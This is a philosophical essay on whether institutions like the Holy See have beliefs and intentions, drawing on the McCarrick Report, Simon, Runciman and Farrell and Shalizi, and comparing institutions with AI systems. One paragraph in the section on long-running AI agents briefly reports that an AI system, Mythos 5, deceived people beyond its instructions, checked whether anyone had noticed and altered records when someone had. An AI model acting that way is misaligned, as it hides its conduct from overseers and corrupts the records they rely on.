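Kirk Ludwig develops the individualist reading of such sentences in great detail in *From Individual to Plural Agency* (2016) and *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). He starts with plural subjects. "The cardinals carried the coffin" could mean that each cardinal carried it by himself, perhaps in turn, so that there were as many carryings as cardinals. More naturally, it means that there was one carrying, and that each cardinal, and nobody else, was an agent of it. Neither reading involves any agent besides the cardinals.

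Ludwig extends this to singular nouns such as "the tribunal", which he takes to refer to the people who hold certain roles at the relevant time. He also needs to explain how one person's act can count as everyone's, which he calls proxy agency. On his account, when Cardinal Pietro Gasparri signed the Lateran Treaty on behalf of Pius XI in 1929, his signature committed the Holy See because the people concerned accepted an arrangement under which it would have that effect.

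Instead of saying that the Church decided to make its penal law stricter, an individualist can say that officials and experts drafted a text and that Francis, whose office let him make law for all Catholics, approved it in order to make it law. This paraphrase is longer but more informative. It still mentions an office and a law, and we cannot explain what a pope is without mentioning the rules for electing one. This is not a serious problem, because the paraphrase was meant to remove the Church as a thinker, and it does so even though the Church's rules still appear in the thoughts of the people it describes.

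The appeal to acceptance is harder to defend. The Church counts infants as members from baptism, though they haven't accepted anything. Some adult Catholics have never heard of canon law, and others think the Pope has no right to make it. Ludwig could plausibly say that enough of the right people accept the arrangement. But then "the Church decided" describes a fairly small number of officials and active Catholics, and Spiegel's requirement of a unanimous wish to belong looks too strong.

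Individualists must also paraphrase claims about obligations that last longer than the people who created them. The Holy See's obligations under the Lateran Treaty have outlived everyone who took part in making it. An individualist has to say something like "whoever holds these offices at a given time has these duties, under rules that people at that time accept", which covers people who are not yet born. The realists' best reply is that even if a paraphrase describes who did what on each occasion, there is still a pattern that survives every change of staff.

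Spiegel answers with a comparison from physics. The laws of thermodynamics describe a gas far more simply than an account of every particle would, but we can reduce them to the statistical mechanics of particles. Likewise, it may be convenient to speak of groups, but that doesn't show that groups exist. The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't obviously help Spiegel, because physicists who explained temperature in terms of moving molecules did not conclude that gases have no temperature. If we could explain everything the Holy See does by describing its officials, we might similarly conclude that its agency consists in how they are organised. List and Pettit could accept that, since they already hold that the facts about a group's members determine the facts about the group. To show that the Holy See has no beliefs at all, an individualist needs a further argument about what beliefs are.

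### What the Holy See knew about McCarrick

Claims about what an institution knows are harder to restate as claims about people than claims about what it decides, because an institution can keep a letter on file that nobody there believes. The case of Theodore McCarrick, a former archbishop of Washington, is an example. According to ANSA (2020), an Italian news agency, Pope Francis removed him from the priesthood in 2019 after a canonical trial found him guilty of sexually abusing seminarians and minors.

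Francis had ordered a study of the archives in October 2018. The Holy See then announced that it was "conscious" that the facts might bring questionable choices to light, in a statement that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) quotes. An individualist can easily take this to mean that the officials who issued the statement realised what the files might contain. The title of the finished study, the Vatican's *Report on the Holy See's Institutional Knowledge and Decision-Making* (2020), is harder to explain this way, because it seems to be about what an institution knew. The report, prepared under the Secretariat of State, is based on a search of the files of the Curia and of the papal embassy in Washington, and on interviews with more than ninety people, lasting between one and thirty hours each.

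Most of the McCarrick Report's findings are nevertheless about named people. One chapter covers what three American bishops knew of McCarrick's misconduct. Another describes how Archbishop Gabriel Montalvo, the papal envoy to the United States, investigated the allegations in the spring of 2000. These included a priest's account of a sexual advance, anonymous letters accusing McCarrick of paedophilia, and reports that he had shared beds with seminarians. In July John Paul II decided against moving McCarrick to Washington. McCarrick then wrote to the Pope's secretary to deny the allegations, and by November the Pope had changed his mind. The McCarrick Report concludes that John Paul II made the decision personally, after taking advice from several people he trusted.

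ANSA reports that the Vatican "was unaware" of the abuse when it promoted McCarrick. For the appointment to Washington, whether this is true depends on what we take "the Holy See knew" to mean:

| Paraphrase of "the Holy See knew" | True in late 2000? |
|---|---|
| Some official had heard the allegations | Yes |
| The envoy responsible for investigating them had heard them | Yes |
| The Pope had heard them | Yes |
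| The Pope believed them | Apparently not |

This counts in favour of the individualist's method. Anyone investigating what went wrong needs to know who had read which letter and how he understood it, and the claim that the Holy See was unaware hides those details.

The method works less well for Francis's papacy. According to the report, nobody gave Francis any documents about the old allegations before 2017, and he had heard only of allegations and rumours about adults, which he believed John Paul II had already considered and rejected. Archbishop Carlo Maria Viganò, a former envoy to the United States, says that he warned Francis in 2013. If the report is right, the letters were in the archives while the one man who could have removed McCarrick knew little of what they contained. An individualist can accurately say that some officials knew parts of the story and that others could have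 found out the rest, but this leaves the phrase "institutional knowledge" with little to refer to except a set of files.

It doesn't help realists much to compare the Holy See to a man who has forgotten something he wrote in his diary, though they might prefer that comparison. On List's own account, an agent's representations have to guide what it does. The letters guided very little during those years, so by that standard the Holy See hardly believed what its archives contained.

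How officials treated the allegations they did hear is better evidence for realism. The Jesuit magazine America reports that people in the Vatican, the American bishops' conference and the embassy all discounted the allegations because they considered the sources unreliable. If any other officials in those posts would have done the same, a list of the individuals responsible leaves out the most important fact, and replacing them without changing how they vetted bishops would not have helped. It is hard to be sure of this. The Vatican summary in the National Catholic Register's *The McCarrick Report* attributes the mistakes partly to witnesses who did not disclose all they knew, and adds that nobody made a precise accusation of harm to a minor until 2017. Franker witnesses might have led the same officials to a different decision. Individualists can also describe the habit of discounting such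 sources as something that clergy learn from one another, though they would still have to explain the outcome by a habit that was not peculiar to any of the people they named.

### As-if intentions

A legislator could decree that the Holy See knows whatever its envoy has read in the course of his duties. Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business ethics, would call this "as-if" intentionality, the only kind he thinks institutions can have. As Fourie summarises the distinction, people have intrinsic intentionality because each of them has a conscious mind in which beliefs and purposes literally exist. On this view, we can speak of a group's intentions only by analogy with a person's, as when a company behaves rather like someone who wants money, or because somebody has declared that others are to treat the group as if it had intentions. Fourie notes that such declarations are common in law.

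Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, also argues that a central argument for corporate moral agency rests on an elementary mistake about wholes and parts. A crowd of pilgrims can fill St Peter's Square although no single pilgrim can, but this doesn't mean that there is an extra being in the square besides the pilgrims. Similarly, a company may have a policy that is not the policy of any one employee, but it doesn't follow that there is a further agent whose policy it is. This is a good objection to that inference, but it doesn't affect List's indispensability argument.

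Velasquez's other objection is that a company's actions begin with individuals. A company acts only when somebody signs, types or lifts something, and that person acts on her own intention, even if the company shaped it. A realist can reply that one event may have two explanations. A clerk types a letter of refusal because her superior told her to, and the Holy See refuses the request because granting it would break a treaty. Both explanations can be true, even if the clerk has never heard of the treaty.

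The argument therefore depends mainly on the distinction between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, which assumes that beliefs require a conscious mind. Functionalists reject this assumption. A man in dreamless sleep still believes that Rome is in Italy, and this seems to be true because of how he would speak and act if he woke up. Velasquez could answer that the sleeper can become conscious, whereas the Holy See cannot. He would then need to show that this difference matters for belief and not only for feeling.

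Pettit argues in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* that corporations are fit to be held responsible for what they do because they are "conversable" agents. An agent is conversable if others can reason with it and hold it to what it says, a test that does not mention consciousness. For example, if a bank refuses a loan and gives its reasons, the applicant can point out an error and expect the bank to reconsider.

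David Rönnegard argues in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015) that corporations fail a different test. A moral agent must be autonomous, meaning able to choose its own intentions, and a corporation is not, because people make every choice within it, including the choice of its procedures. The discursive dilemma gives List and Pettit a partial answer. In a passage that Spiegel quotes, they call a group's conclusion "autonomous" when the group votes on the premises, because the members' views on that conclusion are neither necessary nor sufficient to determine it. But Rönnegard means more than this by autonomy. The total on a restaurant bill is also independent of what the diners think they should pay, and the bill does not choose its total. A panel that notices an inconsistency in its views and discusses how to remove it seems closer to choosing, but Rönnegard can reply that the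 individual judges do the noticing and discussing.

### Groups as useful fictions

Lars Moen takes a milder position. He accepts that treating a group as an agent is often useful, but argues that the agent is a fiction, because we can explain the group's supposed attitudes by what its members are trying to achieve.

The three church judges from the earlier example show how this might work. If they voted separately on the act and on imputability, they would convict. But Judge B thinks that the priest was out of his mind and wants an acquittal, which B can get by voting, insincerely, that the priest didn't do it. Two of the three judges would then have denied the act, and the priest would go free. The tribunal's official view would be that the charge was unproved, although most of its members believe that the priest did it. To understand why the tribunal "thinks" this, we have to know what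 B wanted.

A realist can accept all of this as an account of where the tribunal's view came from. People also form beliefs through processes they know nothing about, and the beliefs are still theirs. Once the tribunal has given its sentence, other officials will act on it without asking about B's motives. But B has plans, unlike the processes in a person's brain, and this weakens the comparison with a single person. In another passage that Spiegel quotes, List and Pettit concede that we describe both a group and its members in terms of beliefs and desires, but do not describe neurons this way. They regard the difference as unimportant, but it matters a good deal for Moen's argument, because an explanation that mentions B's aims is already the kind of explanation that group agency was supposed to provide.

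How much this proves depends on how often strategic voting decides the outcome. If judges always voted strategically, their tribunal would be little more than a place where they bargained. But if they nearly always vote as they believe, as they are expected to under church law, we can often predict the tribunal's next judgment better from its rules and past decisions than from guesses about anyone's private aims.

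### The Catholic account of intellect

Catholic teaching on wrongdoing is close to the individualist view. In *Reconciliatio et Paenitentia* (1984), John Paul II wrote that sin in the proper sense is always the act of an individual, and that an institution is "not in itself the subject of moral acts". He allowed Catholics to speak of social sin, but only if they remembered that it results from many personal sins. By that standard, responsibility for the mistakes in the McCarrick affair lies with the people who made them, including John Paul II.

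Two recent documents on AI explain more fully what kind of being the Church considers able to think. One is *Antiqua et Nova*, which two departments of the Curia published in January 2025. It criticises the functional view of intelligence, on which a system is intelligent if it produces suitable responses, however it produces them. Following Thomas Aquinas, it describes human intelligence as having two sides: *intellectus*, the direct grasp of a truth, and *ratio*, the step-by-step reasoning that leads to a judgment. Both belong to the whole person, a unity of body and soul, who also learns from illness, reconciliation and friendship. On this account, AI can perform tasks that we associate with thought, but it does not think.

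Leo XIV says much the same in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026). In paragraph 99, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *RTMH*, he writes that AI systems have no bodies, experiences or conscience, and feel neither joy nor pain. He says they do not understand what they produce because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people become wise. He describes their learning as statistical adaptation to data and feedback.

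Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects that much of this is asserted without evidence. Paragraph 98 gives the objection some force, because Leo admits there that even the designers of these systems have a limited understanding of them and that their internal representations remain unknown. The two paragraphs are consistent if Leo's denial rests on a view of what understanding is, rather than on anything scientists have found inside the machines. But then readers who do not already share his view of the human person have little reason to accept the denial.

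Chris Olah (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic who leads research into the internal structure of AI models, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical in Vatican City. In remarks published by Anthropic, he said that his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease". He said he did not know what this meant and asked for continued discernment. Olah did not mention paragraph 99 or say that he disagreed with it, but Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, took him to be flatly contradicting it. Mowshowitz also hears a gentle correction of the Pope, but sees no inherent contradiction, since a state could function as joy does in a system that has no soul. This seems right, because Olah's findings would contradict Leo only if functioning as joy does were enough to make a state joy, and Leo rejects that assumption. The findings do make it harder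 to be as certain as Leo is in paragraph 99.

If Leo's reasons show that a language model does not understand its answers, they seem to show equally that the Holy See does not understand its decrees. The Holy See has no body either, and it does not feel pain or make friends. It adapts to data and feedback when officials revise a law after reading comments from bishops' conferences. Yet *Antiqua et Nova* says that the Church is offering "its experience" to the debate.

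A Catholic can reply that the people who wrote and approved the decrees understand them, whereas a language model has no members who could understand what it writes. On this view, "the mind of the Church" means what its members have thought and handed on. *Antiqua et Nova* stresses that people learn with and through others. When Francis wrote that "we have learned from experience", the "we" could therefore refer to a long succession of people who taught one another, and not to any learner besides them.

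In *Lumen Gentium* (1964), the bishops of the Second Vatican Council taught that the Holy Spirit gives life to the Church, and that the whole body of the faithful cannot err in matters of belief. Some Catholics who accept this may think that the Church has a unity of mind that no description of its members could capture. But God would be the source of that unity, so the idea is closer to the higher force that Pettit rejects in Hegel than to anything in List's account. It would also give us no reason to think that a company or a civil court has a mind, or even that the Curia does, considered as a bureaucracy.

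## The view that institutions process information without having minds

Some writers accept that an institution can do things its members could not do separately, but deny that this makes it another thinker alongside them. They regard the Holy See as a set of arrangements for collecting, storing and passing on information, which lets a few thousand officials deal with a worldwide Church. On their view, it is more than the sum of those officials, because they would achieve much less without the arrangements, but it has no beliefs or intentions of its own, any more than a postal system does.

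### Herbert Simon on organisations

This view owes most to Herbert Simon, an American political scientist who won the Nobel Prize in economics and helped found AI research. Simon thought that human rationality is "bounded". People can't list every option and work out all the consequences, so they "satisfice", which means they choose the first option they find that is good enough. Organisations let people with this limitation handle problems too big for any one of them. *Herbert Simon's theories of organizations* (2019) quotes his definition of an organisation as a "pattern of communications and relations among a group of human beings", which includes their processes for making and implementing decisions.

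In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) calls companies and markets "vast distributed computers". He compares a company's decision to the execution of a large computer program, in which each subroutine has its own task and relies on local information, and nobody needs to be an expert on the whole. A church court's ruling on a marriage fits this description. One official takes statements from the couple and their witnesses. A psychologist may assess one of the spouses, and another official, the defender of the bond, looks for arguments that the marriage is valid. The judges combine the results without needing the psychologist's expertise.

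He had once taken the comparison literally. In January 1956, Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had written a program to prove theorems in logic, but their computer had not arrived. According to Simon's account, quoted in Shalizi (2025), *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, they wrote each subroutine and each part of the memory on an index card and gave the cards to Simon's wife, their three children and some graduate students. Each person carried out the instructions on one card when called on, and together they proved the theorems. The youngest child, who was nine, probably did not understand the proofs, but the group could produce them without her understanding them.

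Simon was wary of saying that organisations know or learn things. In *Bounded Rationality and Organizational Learning*, Simon (1989) writes, "All learning takes place inside individual human heads." An organisation can therefore learn only when its members do or when it takes in new members who already know something. He advises specifying where in the organisation a piece of knowledge is stored, because this determines whether it is available to the people who need it. This is good advice for the McCarrick case, where the letters were in the archives but Francis apparently did not see them when it mattered.

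Simon also thought that some patterns belong to the organisation, although his view so far sounds like individualism. He describes an experiment with two groups of five people. In one, everyone communicates through a coordinator, and in the other, the members form a circle and each communicates only with two neighbours. Once they are used to this, the experimenter lets everyone talk to everyone else, but under time pressure each group will probably stick to its old pattern. The experimenter then swaps one person from each group at a time until the groups have exchanged all their members. Simon predicts that each group will still keep its original pattern. He believed that somebody had run this experiment but could not find the reference, so the result is best treated as a plausible guess.

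If the guess is right, it creates a difficulty for List and Pettit. Part of the case for treating the Holy See as an agent was that its projects continue when its officials change. The circle also survives a complete change of members, yet it doesn't believe or want anything. Persistence through changes of staff can therefore be mere habit, and a defender of group agency has to show that the group has a lasting goal, which it would pursue by other means if the usual ones failed. Simon concludes only that we talk about organisations, as chemists talk about molecules and not quarks, because we can often say a great deal at that level without describing everything underneath.

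*Herbert Simon’s theories of organizations* argues that Simon was too confident in organisational decision-making, given the failures of Boeing, Purdue Pharma and the American disaster agency FEMA. That seems a fair criticism of his optimism, but it doesn't count against comparing organisations to computers, since computers can also run bad programs.

### Hybrid bodies and artificial agents

Brown adds that writing is a technology that lets people store and manipulate information in ways that purely oral societies cannot. Institutions with written codes become "hybrid bodies" in which people and codes together produce something different from, and more powerful than, either alone. Canon law does nothing by itself, but without laws or records, Curia officials would have to settle each marriage case from scratch and would soon contradict one another.

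Brown does not think the technology determines what happens. Christian Europe broke up into rival states and churches after printing spread literacy at the end of the Middle Ages, even though wider literacy might have seemed likely to strengthen an institution that ran on documents. These states and churches were hybrid bodies too. He writes that all of them "apparently" had their own purposes and strategies, but does not say whether they really did.

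The political scientist David Runciman goes further, arguing in *The Handover* (2023) that states and corporations are artificial agents which people built centuries before AI. He was already comparing them with thinking machines in a 2017 talk at an AI conference. His argument begins with Thomas Hobbes, who in *Leviathan* (1651) called the state an "artificial man" and compared it to a watch. On Runciman's reading, Hobbes did not think that the state was intelligent. Hobbes feared that groups were stupider than their members, and wanted a mechanism that would keep working even if a fool was in charge. On this reading, the state's superhuman power is its ability to act, not to think.

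Runciman supports this by separating thought from action. A thermostat turns on the heating without knowing what it is doing. The slaves who built the pyramids combined their strength but took no part in the decisions, while a group of mathematicians can solve a problem together without physical effort. An artificial person, in the old sense that Hobbes used, is something to which we attribute words and actions, like the mask (*persona*) an actor wore, and it doesn't have to be able to think for itself.

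Runciman counts the Catholic Church as a corporate body that has lasted for two millennia, but argues that modern states and companies have more in common with smart machines than with such predecessors, mainly because the modern forms are easy to copy. Similar institutions work in Denmark and South Korea, for example, even though the countries are very different. This doesn't clearly exclude the Church, which was setting up dioceses on several continents before most modern companies existed. The Code of Canon Law requires every Latin diocese to have a vicar general, a chancellor and a finance council. Runciman could reply that this uniformity is fairly modern, since the first Code dates from 1917.

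Runciman's most striking example, which Brown quotes from a podcast, is a plan, found in the Soviet archives, to destroy Western Europe at the first sign of trouble. Runciman comments that "no human beings could think like that, but the state did." Taken literally, this is wrong, because human beings must have written the plan. But no officer needed to want the outcome. Each could have worked out one part of the plan from assumptions that somebody else had set, as Simon says people in organisations normally do. A group can therefore reach a decision that would appal most of its members without the state having thought anything.

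### Markets, bureaucracies and language models

The most developed recent version of the view is in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), by the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans. They argue that it is a mistake to see large AI models primarily as intelligent agents.

This view starts from the fact that people depend on what others have found out. Cultural technologies such as writing, print and internet search give people access to that knowledge. Social technologies such as markets, bureaucracies and elections also reorganise it so that large numbers of people can coordinate. For example, someone buying bread doesn't have to know about the harvest, the cost of fuel or the baker's rent, because the price combines them into one number. Election results and gross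 domestic product (GDP) figures are similar summaries. Each is useful because it leaves out most of the details, and nobody can work them out from the summary alone.

Farrell and colleagues argue that large models do the same for text and images. A language model condenses an enormous amount of human writing and lets people rearrange it, for instance by turning a simple argument into flowery metaphors. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing, through a machine, with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers whose ratings the developers used in training. It feels like a conversation with one helpful person. People have always found it easier to think about large systems by imagining characters, and Farrell and colleagues describe chatbots as successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit. They think it is a mistake to treat chatbots as agents, just as it is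 to treat markets and states that way.

On this account, large models lack abilities that people and other animals have: perceiving a changing world and acting on it, building new models of it, revising them when we get more evidence, and coming up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues say that large models "have no conception of truth and falsity", which is why they make things up. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could have these abilities one day, since brains do, and that some work in robotics aims at them. But they claim that in 2025 such systems were very far from human abilities, and that making language models bigger would not close the gap.

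Shalizi says more bluntly in his own essay that language models don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does. If someone tells a model to "be an agent", it produces the kind of text that would follow a description of an agent, which he thinks is different from being one. He thinks worrying that such a model will become uncontrollable makes about as much sense as having nightmares about library card catalogues going feral.

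### What a parish return leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, call these useful summaries "coarse-grainings", meaning simplified representations that are meant to capture the most important features of something complex. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission, and the troop's rough agreement about who would beat whom is a coarse-graining that saves each monkey from having to remember every fight. Large societies need summaries that work among strangers.

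An invented parish shows how this works in the Church. Its priest baptises forty children in a year. Under canon 877, the parish must record each baptism in a register. Suppose that the parish then reports its total to the diocese, and the diocese reports to Rome:

| Record | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Baptismal register | Names of the child, parents, sponsors and minister, with dates and places | Why the parents came, and whether they will come back |
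| Parish return | 40 baptisms | Who the children were |
| Diocesan total | 6,000 baptisms | Which parishes are growing |
| National figure | The trend for the country | How the dioceses differ |

Each step makes the information easier to use, but also hides differences between situations. Nobody in Rome could read every register, but an official there can see at once that baptisms are falling in one country and rising in another. If two parishes each report forty baptisms, though, anyone who decides on the basis of that number alone has to treat them alike, even if the families in one come to Mass every week and most of those in the other came only once, because the local Catholic school gives priority to baptised children.

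Such summaries can also favour some people over others. If a bishop assigns priests according to the number of baptisms, a parish of pensioners with three baptisms, sixty funerals and hundreds of sick people to visit will seem to need hardly any help. Once priests know that the bishop is counting baptisms, they also have a reason to be less strict about preparing parents for them. The number may then rise although nothing else has improved.

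Farrell and Shalizi give real cases of both problems. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners bought from farmers, then mixed good grain with worse, using just enough good grain to get the whole lot into a more profitable grade. The farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how, because the system looked purely technical. More recently, leaders in China have judged provincial officials partly by whether GDP rose in their provinces, and the officials have responded by manipulating the statistics.

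Language models have a related weakness. Developers train them to do well on average, which tends to make them worse at unusual cases. A poorly trained model might wrongly tell an Eastern Catholic couple that a deacon can marry them, because deacons can do so in the much larger Latin Church and most writing about Catholic weddings concerns Latin ones. Farrell and Shalizi add that a human official can use a strange case to refine her understanding of the policy, whereas an algorithm may apply the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence.

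All this helps predict what an institution or a model will get wrong. But it doesn't show that either lacks a mind, because brains also work with coarse-grainings. Farrell and Shalizi say that no organism can grasp its environment in full detail. Simon drew nearly the opposite conclusion about machines from the same idea. He thought that human thinking is also information processing, and in 1958 he and Newell announced that machines that think already existed. To conclude that a system has no intentions because it compresses information, one needs a further premise about what intentions require.

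### Goals and drives

Runciman agrees with Farrell and Shalizi that states and companies are the right precedents for AI, but he thinks AI systems are entering a world that already contains powerful artificial agents. Farrell and Shalizi hold that the older systems, like current AI, "lack anything that can reasonably be described as intentionality", and that people have merely treated bureaucracies, nations and markets as if they were intelligent agents.

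Part of this is a disagreement about the word "agent". Runciman requires only an ability to act in the world, with or without thought. Farrell and colleagues mean something that revises its picture of the world and invents new goals. List's conditions fall between these and suggest that the social-technology argument groups together things we should keep apart. A market has no procedure for deciding what to aim at, and nobody can ask it for its reasons. Simon describes experiments in which simulated buyers and sellers knew only the highest price they should pay or the lowest they should accept, and the market still moved towards a balance of supply and demand almost as quickly as one with rational traders. It is hard to see any goal in such a market besides the traders' own. The Holy See, by contrast, has stated aims and revises its rules in light of them.

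Farrell and Shalizi say little to defend their claim about intentionality and refer to an essay Shalizi wrote in 2010. Farrell quotes the relevant passage in *Understanding AI as a social technology*, in which Shalizi says that markets and bureaucracies have an implacable "drive" to expand, and that words like "agenda" or "purpose" would be too anthropomorphic for systems that are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence, yet ceaselessly calculating".

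The idea of a drive does describe something real. Suppose that every department head in a ministry hires an assistant whenever the budget allows, because a larger staff brings prestige. The ministry will grow for decades, although no document sets this as a goal and nobody has decided on it. It would be misleading to say that the ministry wants to grow. A papal election differs because the cardinals have a written goal and know when they have not yet reached it. An individualist can say that this goal belongs to the cardinals, but calling it a drive leaves out this difference.

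So the view fits markets and the unplanned tendencies of bureaucracies better than it fits an institution's deliberate decisions. To defend it for those decisions, Farrell and Shalizi would need either arguments from List's opponents or a new one.

### Evans on collective agency

Evans, who co-wrote the Science article, has since described institutions quite differently. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that a corporation or state "acts with collective agency that no individual member can fully control". They expect AI to develop in the same way, through large societies of people and AI agents rather than a single godlike mind.

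Evans and colleagues argue from history that groups made earlier leaps in intelligence possible. In their account, language let people pass on knowledge so that no one had to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy then let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any of their members lived. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what the system did for the economy, and they conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". They place language models in the same series because the models learn from the accumulated record of people communicating, and they cite the Science article in support. They also find something like a debate inside the reasoning of a single model. They think the next step is already visible in agents that copy themselves, give the copies different parts of a task and then combine the results.

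The scribe is a good example of Simon's point that a system can solve problems nobody in it understands, but a weaker example of collective agency. The grain accounts may have been more useful than anything he could have worked out alone, but the same is true of a market price, and that doesn't show that a market is an agent. Similarly, the fact that no individual can fully control a corporation doesn't show that it is an agent, because no individual can control a traffic jam either. Evans and colleagues mostly take collective agency for granted. Their paper shows that one can accept the cultural part of the Science argument and still believe in group agents, but it gives little reason to believe in them. This difference doesn't seem to have ended the collaboration, as Evans wrote again with Farrell and Gopnik in *The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart*, which defends social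 science.

A more practical disagreement concerns roles. Evans and colleagues say that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined slots, whoever occupies them, and they propose to build similar institutions for AI agents. Simon would accept that roles matter, but in his view a role guides where people look for information, which goals they consider and how they reason about a problem, without prescribing what they do. If he is right, a slot needs an occupant who can reason about cases its designers did not foresee. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI systems do this as well as human officials. How the two compare will probably differ between roles, and it will change as the systems improve.

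### AI agents that carry out long tasks

Farrell and colleagues wrote about large models early in 2025, and the systems people use now often do much more than answer questions. Salvaggio (2026), in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, says that this "agentic turn" complicates the work of AI's critics, because companies now sell AI as a way to build things and not just as a source of knowledge. Dean Ball's *Among the Agents* lists some of what he has made with coding agents: an automated options trader, a program that monitors part of the art market, a new blog with its own publishing software, and dozens of games and simulations. The sociologist Mark Carrigan tried similar tools and found that they could conceive and carry out projects with minimal instructions. He admits in *Why we need a machine sociology #5* that this has made him much less certain that artificial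 general intelligence is nonsense.

Shalizi and Gopnik still hold the social-technology view. The subtitle of Shalizi's March 2026 talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, describes generative AI as "information retrieval and synthesis". HowTheLightGetsIn's *Human minds are not machines* presents Gopnik's argument that large models summarise what people have produced, while children learn by experimenting, playing and caring.

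But it has become harder to treat an AI agent as a kind of library. When a coding agent reads an error message and changes its program, it does something like noticing that it has the wrong book and trying another shelf, which a card catalogue can't do. Such an agent seems to meet List's conditions for agency at least roughly, as Pettit's robot did.

Some agents also keep a memory. In *The marionette theater of AI*, Underwood describes "stateful" agents on social media that make plans, decide to remember certain people and write notes to themselves, though they sometimes forget to. He compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes. An institution would be an equally good comparison. Like the Holy See, such an agent keeps part of what it has learned in files, which are useful only if something consults them at the right moment.

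Shalizi's remark about prompting is still a serious objection, since the model may only produce the kind of text an agent would produce, which the surrounding software then carries out. Yet if the text is a command to send an email, somebody receives an email, and if the next command takes the reply into account, the system is responding to the world. Anyone who still denies that it has a real goal needs a reason something like Velasquez's view that goals require a conscious mind. It isn't enough that the model learned from human writing, since people also learn most of what they know from others.

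Changes in training also weaken the comparison with a library. Shalizi's description of a model that reproduces the distribution of its training text best fits the first stage of training. He acknowledges that developers can aim for a different distribution, and that training on human ratings does this to some extent. Training on problems with checkable answers may also teach a model methods that nobody wrote down. The resulting model still depends heavily on human culture, but it is no longer just a summary of it.

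Farrell and Shalizi offer another reason for doubt in their 2026 essay. They say that language models are not optimisers, and they cite research in which models became "hot messes" as they reasoned for longer. That unreliability matters a great deal to anyone who wants to hand a government department over to AI, but it is a poor test of agency. Simon's theory was that people don't optimise either, and an official who settles for a good enough plan and gets confused after hours of work is still an agent.

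Most of these goals do come from people. Ball's options trader follows an investment idea that Ball developed, much as a clerk in the Curia follows a superior's instructions. Someone who denies that the Curia has intentions can say that the clerk and the superior have them, but an AI agent contains no people who could have the intentions instead. The deceptions of Mythos 5 went well beyond its instructions, so it is not easy to find a person who intended them. Either nobody intended them, as with the growth of the ministry, or the system did. Unlike the growth of the ministry, however, the deceptions involved checking whether anyone had noticed and changing the records when somebody had.

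## Whether a written code can think or learn

Brown denies that the code of canon law is alive, but he says of changes to the Vatican's rules, "that's how the system learns". Both claims may be true, but it isn't obvious how a system could learn by changing something that cannot think, and the answer depends largely on what we mean by a code.

### Texts, procedures and processes

Under canon 1083, a man cannot validly marry before the age of sixteen, nor a woman before fourteen. The words printed in the Code are a text. The procedure is the method they describe, which is to find out how old each spouse was on the wedding day and treat the marriage as invalid if either was too young. An English translation is a different text that describes the same procedure. A process is a particular occasion on which a person or machine carries out the procedure, as when a tribunal official checks the birth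 certificates of a couple who married in Naples in 2019.

Only the process takes time and can go wrong, for instance because the official misreads a date. A procedure can be bad, but it cannot make a mistake or, strictly speaking, change. If a pope raised the minimum age to eighteen, officials would start to follow a different procedure. A text can change because people can edit it, but it does not learn anything when they do.

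Brown compares canon law to an algorithm and concludes that it isn't alive, but he is considering a text or a procedure apart from any process that carries it out. Hardly anyone would disagree with him about that, since people who believe that computers can think mean running programs, not the printed code of a chess program.

### Why no text can apply itself

In Lewis Carroll's short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), the Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true then Z must be true. He writes C down and the Tortoise accepts it, but it still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs (D), that if A, B and C are true then Z must be true,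 and so on without end. Adding premises does not help, because someone still has to draw the conclusion. In the same way, a judge may accept canon 1083 and accept that the groom was fifteen, but he still has to conclude that the marriage was invalid.

Immanuel Kant had found a similar problem at an earlier stage, when somebody has to recognise that a case falls under a rule. If we always needed a rule for deciding when a rule applies, he argues in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), we would need another rule for applying that one. He calls the ability to apply a rule without a further rule "judgement". People can practise it but cannot learn it from instruction, so a judge may know many fine legal rules and still apply them badly. Canon 1095, for example, makes a marriage invalid if one spouse had a grave lack of discretion of judgement about the essential duties of marriage. The canon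 does not specify how grave the lack must be. Church courts have developed criteria, but a judge still has to decide whether a particular couple meets them.

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known version of this argument. A pupil who has learned to add two continues the series after 1000 with 1004, 1008 and 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. The teacher could offer a more careful formula, but the pupil could misunderstand that too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people with a shared training show this grasp in what they do.

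The Code contains rules for its own interpretation, but these rules need interpreting too. Canon 17 requires readers to follow the proper meaning of the words in their text and context. If doubt remains, they must turn to parallel passages, the purpose of the law and the mind of the legislator. An official may then be unsure which passages are parallel. Under canon 27, custom is the best interpreter of laws, which is close to Wittgenstein's answer.

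These arguments show that something other than a text has to apply the text, but not that it has to be a mind. A pocket calculator can follow the rule for adding two without consulting a second rule about how to follow it, because its circuits are built to add that way. One could object that the calculator merely behaves as the rule requires, whereas a person can follow the rule and notice when he has broken it. That objection seems right about calculators, but it is harder to say whether it would be right about every machine.

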